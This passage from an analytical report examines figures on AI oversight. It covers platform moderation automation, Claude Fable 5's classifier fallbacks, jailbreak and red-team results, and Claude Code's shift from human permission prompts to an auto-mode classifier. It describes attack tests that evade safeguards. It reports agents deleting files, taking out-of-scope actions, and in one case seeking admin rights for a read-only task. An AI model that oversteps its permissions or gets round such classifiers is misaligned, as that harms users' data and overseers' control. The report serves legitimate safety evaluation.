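| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Report describes extensive automation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Report counts 53% more actions on TikTok's own initiative |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated | Report gives very high levels of full automation |
| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | Report describes extensive automation |
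| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | Report counts 21 million actions that are missing from the database |

The companies appear to use the labels differently, so the third column is not evidence that TikTok automates more than Facebook. X's entries are implausible, because X marked nearly all its decisions as manual although it made them on the day the post appeared.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) already noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive full automation in one place and none in the other. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partly automated decisions as fully automated, most of the difference for Facebook disappeared. Meta therefore seems to file decisions that software made alone under "partly automated". If it does the same with language models, the database would show the same shift from "not automated" to "partly automated"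 whether a model took over review requests from people or only advised the people handling them.

The new reports also have to include accuracy figures for automated moderation. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall, or catch rate, of 52%. Both figures can be true, because if one post in a thousand breaks the rules, software that misses 48% of violations is still right about more than 99.9% of posts. The definitions must vary between companies, since YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements.

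Even in a consistent series of reports, the automated share can fall without a matching move toward human review, because the mix of removals changes. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) collects the removals in Instagram's first four DSA reports. Between the second and third, the automated share fell from 96% to 87%, while spam removals, almost all automated, dropped from 30 million to 5 million. By Kitagawa's method, 6.8 of the 9.6 points come from the smaller weight of spam, and only 2.8 from lower automation of spam and of other removals. The same calculation isn't possible for the first report, because 71 million of its 76 million removals belong to no listed category.

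The database also leaves out every case in which a reviewer or a model assessed a post and left it up. Outsiders can estimate how many restrictions involved software, but they can't calculate the share of review requests that people still decide, so they can't check the *Financial Times* figure.

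## Requests Claude Fable 5 hands to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it was the most capable model the company had ever offered to the public. Anthropic also set a rule that a less capable Claude model would answer requests on certain subjects. It tightened this rule in July and loosened it in August and September, and published figures for most of the changes. Because the figures are in different units, outsiders can tell whether the share of diverted requests rose or fell, but not how large it was.

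### How a request reaches the weaker model

Classifiers check every request to Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They also check everything else the model reads, such as files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a flag. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic now also lists a narrow set of tasks in developing large language models.

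When a classifier flags a request, a Claude Opus model answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. In June, Opus 4.8 was the fallback for every subject. By August, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

Opus is the trusted handler here because it can do less damage than Fable 5 if the user turns out to be malicious. Hospitals and banks, by contrast, send doubtful cases to people who can judge them better. A harmless user whose request is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one. Flagging a harmless request by mistake therefore does less harm than refusing it would, so Anthropic can flag more requests.

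Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. The first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) as input. It screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the escalated traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it receives only the traffic the probe escalates.

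One flag can divert many requests, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Suppose there are 100 conversations of 20 requests each. The classifiers flag the 11th request in five of them, and nobody switches back. Then 5% of conversations have a fallback, the classifiers flag 0.25% of requests, and Opus answers 2.5%. Any of these three percentages could reasonably be called the diverted share.

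A flagged request doesn't always fall back to the weaker model. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic blocks them because classifiers make mistakes, and a request that looks 95% safe will sometimes be dangerous.

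In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
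| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

("Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders do it.) The safety margin covers much of the third category and part of the fourth.

Widening the margin has the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold. In an invented example, 100 of a service's 100,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier flags 80 of them and 300 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it flags 97 and 3,000. The share of requests sent to the weaker model rises from 0.4% to 3.1%, which adds 17 harmful requests and 2,700 harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the 17 include an attack on a hospital and the harmless requests get nearly the same answers from Opus. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

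The margin also makes it harder to judge how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and some jailbreaks only unlock requests within the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic argues that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor in this way. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm gets through.

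The term "false positive" also becomes ambiguous. A harmless request in the margin is a false positive in the usual sense, because a classifier flagged it. But the system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which might exclude requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

### From launch to the July return

On release day, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It called this "early data", and the sessions must have taken place before the general release. Early testers included the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC. If the data came mostly from companies like these, it probably contained fewer health questions than the public would ask.

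A rate near 5% would be high by Anthropic's standards. Its earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions related to weapons. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that one version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and in January 2026 that a newer version refused 0.05%. Those figures are shares of requests, while the 5% is a share of sessions. If refusals were independent, a session of 20 requests would have a 1% chance of at least one refusal at the 0.05% rate. The increase in affected sessions could then be about fivefold, not the hundredfold suggested by comparing 5% directly with 0.05%.

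When Fable 5 launched, users couldn't see the interventions that limited its help with developing frontier AI models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, a different unit from the earlier figures. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

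Anthropic apologised within days and said it would turn the hidden limits into visible fallbacks. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), said that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After this change, users would have seen more fallbacks even if Anthropic interfered with the same requests. If the visible safeguards had to be broader, the number of requests it interfered with also rose.

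On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. When the model returned on July 1, it had a stricter cybersecurity classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

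Some users concluded that the model itself had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that an outside benchmark soon showed that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's brief news summary, *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, reports a drop of about 10 points on one benchmark since June.

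A drop like this gives outsiders a rough way to estimate the diverted share:

drop in score = extra share of tasks diverted × gap between the two models on those tasks

If Opus's success rate on the diverted tasks was 30 percentage points lower than Fable's would have been, a 10-point drop would mean a third of the tasks had moved to Opus. The gap can't exceed 100 points, so at least 10% of tasks must have moved, if nothing else about the test changed and the drop wasn't partly chance. These are shares of difficult test tasks, and everyday coding sessions may have had far fewer fallbacks.

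### The biology update in August

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced a new classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable could answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to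 Opus 5.

Anthropic also estimated how much *all* fallbacks would fall in each product. It expected falls of 67% on Claude.ai, its chat service; 55% on Cowork, an agent for office work; 17% on Claude Code, its coding agent; and 7% on its developer platform. These percentages make it possible to estimate how many of the fallbacks biology had been causing:

biology's share of fallbacks before the update = fall in all fallbacks / fall in biology fallbacks

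The table assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% in every product and that other fallbacks stayed the same.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

On these assumptions, biology had caused about four in five fallbacks in the chat service, but only one in five in Claude Code, where most of the rest presumably came from cybersecurity. Programmers would therefore have seen only slightly fewer fallbacks in August than in July, while people asking about blood tests would have seen far fewer.

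But the assumption of equal cuts is probably wrong. The update mainly helped with everyday questions, and people who use Claude Code for biology are more likely to be doing research that Anthropic still diverts. If biology fallbacks in Claude Code fell by only 50%, biology had caused 34% of all fallbacks there, compared with 20% in the table. The estimate for Claude.ai can vary less. Biology fallbacks there must have fallen by at least 67%, because biology can't have caused more than 100% of all fallbacks.

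The company-wide effect also depends on how the fallbacks were split between products. If Claude.ai and Claude Code were the only products, the total number of fallbacks would fall by 57% if 80% of them had been on Claude.ai, and by 27% if 80% had been in Claude Code.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests to write exploits, or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have, still go to a weaker model. Anthropic considers work on compiled programs more typical of attackers.

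The same announcement also says that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, which is different from 60% fewer interventions. Suppose the old safeguards intervened on 100 requests, of which 40 were searches for vulnerabilities in source code, 40 were other harmless requests, and 20 were risky. The new rules allow all 40 vulnerability searches, and a better classifier lets through 20 of the other harmless requests. Interventions fall by 60%, but false positives fall by 50% if the vulnerability searches never counted as false positives, and by 75% if they did.

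Anthropic measures the 60% cut in cybersecurity interventions against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter ones from July. If those had doubled the number of interventions since June, the cut would leave it only 20% below its level at launch. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the changes seem to have more than reversed July's increase.

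The September announcement also repeats the 85% figure for biology, but applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the figure had covered all biology-related fallbacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists the 85% alongside the cybersecurity figure as part of the new release, so readers could easily mistake it for a second 85% cut and conclude that biology fallbacks had fallen by almost 98%.

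Fable 5.1's safeguards still intervened more often than Opus 5's, and they affected ordinary coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations, scored 60.9%. paddo points out that the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. By the formula above, the safeguards must have affected at least 5% of attempts, assuming the gap in scores isn't due to chance. If Opus's success rate on the diverted tasks was 30 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1's, the safeguards affected 17% of attempts.

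Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep reducing these interventions. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Customers complain about false positives, but hardly anyone notices when a harmful request gets through.

As of September, Anthropic charged for some requests that its classifiers blocked before the model answered, to discourage coordinated attacks. It charged only for biology, distillation and AI development requests, where it said false positives were rarest. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that point were free, which suggests that false positives were still more common there.

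Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It also describes expanded programs that give vetted organisations access to Mythos. These programs could lower the share of Fable's requests diverted to a weaker model, even if its classifiers stayed the same, because security professionals who often trigger fallbacks would move to Mythos.

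### Why the figures don't form a series

The published figures for the year are these:

| Date | Change | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Launch | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | None | |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

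A fall in interventions doesn't necessarily lower the share of affected sessions by the same proportion, so the reductions can't simply be applied in turn to the 5% figure. Suppose 5% of Claude Code sessions have interventions, with an average of four in each. A 60% cut could remove every intervention from three fifths of those sessions, which would lower the share to 2%. It could also lower the average from 4 to 1.6 in each affected session, which would leave the share at 5%.

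Combining the last two changes gives a rough estimate for Claude Code. Of every 100 fallbacks in July, the biology update would have left 83, and by the earlier estimate 80 of those had nothing to do with biology. If all 80 came from cybersecurity, a 60% cut would leave 32 of them, for a total of 35 fallbacks. If a quarter of the 80 came from distillation or AI development, the total would be 47. Both results assume that "interventions" and "fallbacks" mean the same thing and that people's sessions didn't change. The second assumption is doubtful, because people may give a better model longer tasks, and longer sessions have more chances to be flagged.

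Anthropic could solve this by running the June, July and September classifiers on the same sample of recent traffic and reporting the share of sessions each one flags. It probably has enough data, because in June it began keeping all traffic from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to help reduce false positives. From September, eligible business customers could opt out, so a sample might leave out some of the largest users.

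### Whether more harm gets through

The 85% cut in biology fallbacks doesn't show whether more harm gets through, because the classifier's catch rate could have stayed the same or fallen sharply. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate. This is weak evidence to justify such a large change in a field where Anthropic says misuse could be catastrophic.

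The evidence for cybersecurity is better. The system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on a test set of harmful requests, which means they flagged essentially all of them. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise familiar kinds of misuse, but weaker evidence that they would catch adversaries who disguise their requests.

Some of the other test data has a similar limitation. To test how the classifiers handle searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic using its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. If the probes miss a kind of request, the sample won't include it, just as fraud investigators' feedback doesn't include payments they never check. For defensive coding, Anthropic used traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whose users may ask for different things than Fable's do.

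The most useful comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is a test in which another language model attacks them. The attacking model gets 400 calls to make the safeguarded model complete an offensive task. It is told when a request has been blocked and can go back to try something else. Anthropic ran the same version of this test eight times on each model and found them about equally resistant. So the large cut in false positives doesn't seem to have made the safeguards much easier to get around, at least for this attacker.

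According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. This is reassuring about Fable's own classifiers, but a diverted request can still end in harm, so the classifiers stop a smaller share of harmful requests than they flag.

Outside testers have mostly looked for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Before Fable 5 launched, participants in a bug bounty (a program that pays people for finding flaws) spent over 1,000 hours without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original safeguards and the July version and considered them extraordinarily strong.

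Three organisations tested Fable 5.1, and the system card summarises their results:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, testers did obtain one by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model.
- 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
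- Gray Swan used an automated attacker. It got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and no working exploits in a separate test with 24 pieces of vulnerable code.

The four Trajectory Labs sessions are a problem for any check that judges each request separately, because Fable 5.1 received requests that Anthropic's rules allow and was never given the overall goal. Stricter classifiers would stop such attempts only by also blocking a lot of ordinary programming. They would achieve little if, as Anthropic thinks, weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help.

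These tests show that skilled testers had trouble getting past the cybersecurity safeguards after Anthropic loosened them, but they don't measure how often harmful requests get through in everyday use. The August biology classifier accounts for the larger percentage cut but has no comparable published result.

### OpenAI's rerouting fault

OpenAI had a similar arrangement in February 2026 for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. When its systems flagged a request as possibly risky cybersecurity work, they rerouted it to an older model. That month, a fault made the systems wrongly flag some users, so people doing ordinary programming got the older model.

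Anthropic's July classifier also sent more harmless coding requests to a weaker model, but this was a known drawback of blocking a particular technique, while OpenAI's fault had no such benefit. Both would have raised the share of requests diverted, and someone who saw only that share might have thought attacks were increasing.

A fault like this can also be hard to see in a monthly average. If a company wrongly diverted a fifth of its requests for six hours, the average share diverted over a 30-day month would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, while hourly figures would show a sudden jump. Flagging users rather than single requests makes such a fault worse, because one mistake can divert everything a person asks until someone corrects it.

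## Approval of coding agents' actions, from people to a classifier

The safeguards on Fable 5 decide which model answers a request. A coding agent needs a further check because it acts on the user's computer, where one bad command can delete a database. Claude Code originally required users to approve commands one at a time. By summer 2026, many users had switched off the approval prompts or were approving nearly all of them. On August 14, Anthropic began using a classifier by default to decide which commands to approve.

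### Permission prompts and how users avoid them

Under its original settings, Claude Code asked users for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The user is the trusted handler here, but Anthropic can count only how many prompts users answer, not how many they read.

Users can reduce the number of prompts in several ways:

- An allow-rule lets Claude run a certain kind of command without asking. Users write these rules in a settings file or create them by clicking "don't ask again".
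- A sandbox isolates Claude from the rest of the computer, so it can act freely inside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that this cuts prompts by 84%.
- Bypass mode skips the permission prompts altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this unsafe in most situations.

Bypass mode, or a broad enough set of rules, amounts to full auto-approval, in which Claude works without any manual approval.

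An allow-rule can permit much more than it appears to. A rule that allows Python, for example, lets Claude do almost anything, including deleting files, by writing a Python program. Each time a user chooses "don't ask again", more actions can run unchecked, and few users remove old rules. The share of actions that are screened therefore tends to fall with use, even if Anthropic changes nothing.

GitHub's Copilot CLI also lets users grant permissions for a whole session, and both it and the code editor Cursor have modes that skip approvals entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script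 contains.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

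One interpretation is that people lose oversight as they get used to the tool. Anthropic favors another, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, stressing that experienced users give agents much more freedom without intervening much more often.

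A change of strategy probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose experience affects only how often people choose auto-approval, and not how often they interrupt within each kind of session. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manually approved sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones. That gap is very large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within each kind of session, perhaps because they take on harder tasks.

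Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption can prevent an hour of wasted work, but most people couldn't react fast enough to stop a command that deletes a folder.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some support to both readings. It found that 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. But developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by reviewing actions more closely or adding safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked logs of their agents' actions.

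The February figures also have several confounders. Claude Code's default at the time was manual approval, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted auto-approval and took a while to find the setting. People who disliked the tool stopped using it and never reached 750 sessions. The data also covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have differed from other people from the start.

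Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. In traffic from developers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds, because the model that classified the traffic sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. If complex tasks grew from a tenth to half of all actions, and the rest were simple, overall involvement would fall from 85% to 77% even if the rate for each kind of task stayed the same.

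### What a 97% approval rate means

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%, so the share that users reject may have more than halved. This is a little surprising, because allow-rules let routine commands run without a prompt, which should leave riskier ones for users to review. Users could be rejecting less because better models propose fewer bad commands.

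The approval rate alone can't show whether people are careless. If 1% of proposed commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%.

Users' permission settings are more worrying. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That growth has to slow, since the share would otherwise pass 100% within a year. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which gives Claude nearly the same access. If these are percentages of all active users, almost everyone with a rule has given Claude free use of the shell. If they are percentages of users with rules, about a quarter of all active users have.

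A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Those sessions may come from a smaller group of heavy users, but 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably right. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, and they usually have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Plans are also written for people to read, and they concern decisions that users tend to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

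### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier.

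The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the classifier would stop alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of the ones it missed.

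Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like the alert fatigue that hospitals worry about, but it could also come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor put the planted prompt at a random position. If not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

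One weakness is that Anthropic tested its own product, using testers who had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, but people would have to become more than six times as good at spotting danger to match the classifier. A more important weakness is that the published comparison includes only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

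### Habituation outside the experiment

Developers' own accounts fit the experiment fairly well. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was still 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents,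 which could have explained it if heavier users both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked the behavior, rather than the self-reports, of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments in their latest reviews than in their first, which Yu and colleagues consider a sign of habituation.

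The comments are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reviewer who approves a change has less reason to comment. Better code from the agents would also raise approvals and reduce comments, and the companies updated their agents during the study. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

People can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the actions that overreached. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused,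 so participants had good reason to stay alert.

Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people more attentive. Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 11 prompts on average but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people approve bad actions only because they see too many prompts.

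### Auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's main subscription plans for individuals and teams. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it.

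Auto mode works as follows:

1. The user's permission rules apply first. Narrow allow-rules still let commands through without a check, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to run any code.
2. A classifier checks the other actions. It aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.
3. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.
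4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. When an employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

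*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) quotes earlier figures from Anthropic, which reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. According to Anthropic, a typical session has about four turns with around 10 actions each. Even at a 0.4% rate, about 15% of such sessions would have at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent.

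False alarms alone could explain why the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. This weakens Anthropic's customer story, which presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful. In a long unattended run, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would use up the limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions. Claude Code would then start asking for approval when nobody may be there to give it.

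### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant deleting rows from a live database or worse. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

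Auto mode was still optional during these sessions, so the people who chose it may have been more careful or had safer tasks. The figures are also shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, serious harm would have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have no advantage if its sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

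I would expect the true difference to favour auto mode, given the experiment, but this comparison adds little evidence on its own.

### Independent tests

Outside testers who attacked auto mode found weaknesses, and Anthropic says it has since reduced them.

Ordinary requests can also cause trouble. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on routine maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but doesn't mention that some of them belong to a colleague.

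| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the user states the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of in-scope ones, which is not much better than blocking at random. The sample included only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, and the classifier missed between 10 and 16 of them when the checks were repeated.

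Most of these failures were not the classifiers' fault, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, all three classifiers missed far fewer violations and blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 repeated tasks. The original user would have known whose files they were, so a person has an advantage over a classifier if the approval prompt shows which files the command will delete.

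The classifier can also miss harm when it correctly identifies what the user wants. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude to run a deployment tool. Auto mode allowed the command, as most people would have, because it was exactly what the user had requested. But the tool also overwrote the project's source code.

Even a routine upgrade can change the share of actions that a classifier blocks. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but Opus had refused to answer in every case that reached the classifier's second, more careful stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

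### Whether the share under trusted control rises

How the share of decisions under trusted control changes depends mostly on whether the classifier counts as a trusted handler. Suppose that before the switch, a quarter of sessions skip all prompts, and allow-rules cover half of the commands in the rest. If people read every prompt, they see 37.5% of commands. After the switch, 80% of sessions use auto mode, where the classifier checks every command except the tenth that narrow allow-rules exempt. Half of the remaining sessions skip all prompts, and the other half still use prompts, with allow-rules covering half of their commands.

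| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands that a person sees | 37.5% | 5% |
| Commands that the classifier checks | 0% | 72% |
| Dangerous commands stopped | 5% | 65% |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 23% | 36% |

The third row uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. The last row deliberately favors people, using the 60% from Yan's study for them and the 46% from Yang and colleagues for the classifier. The split between modes is invented, and the table omits cases where Claude asks the user after a block.

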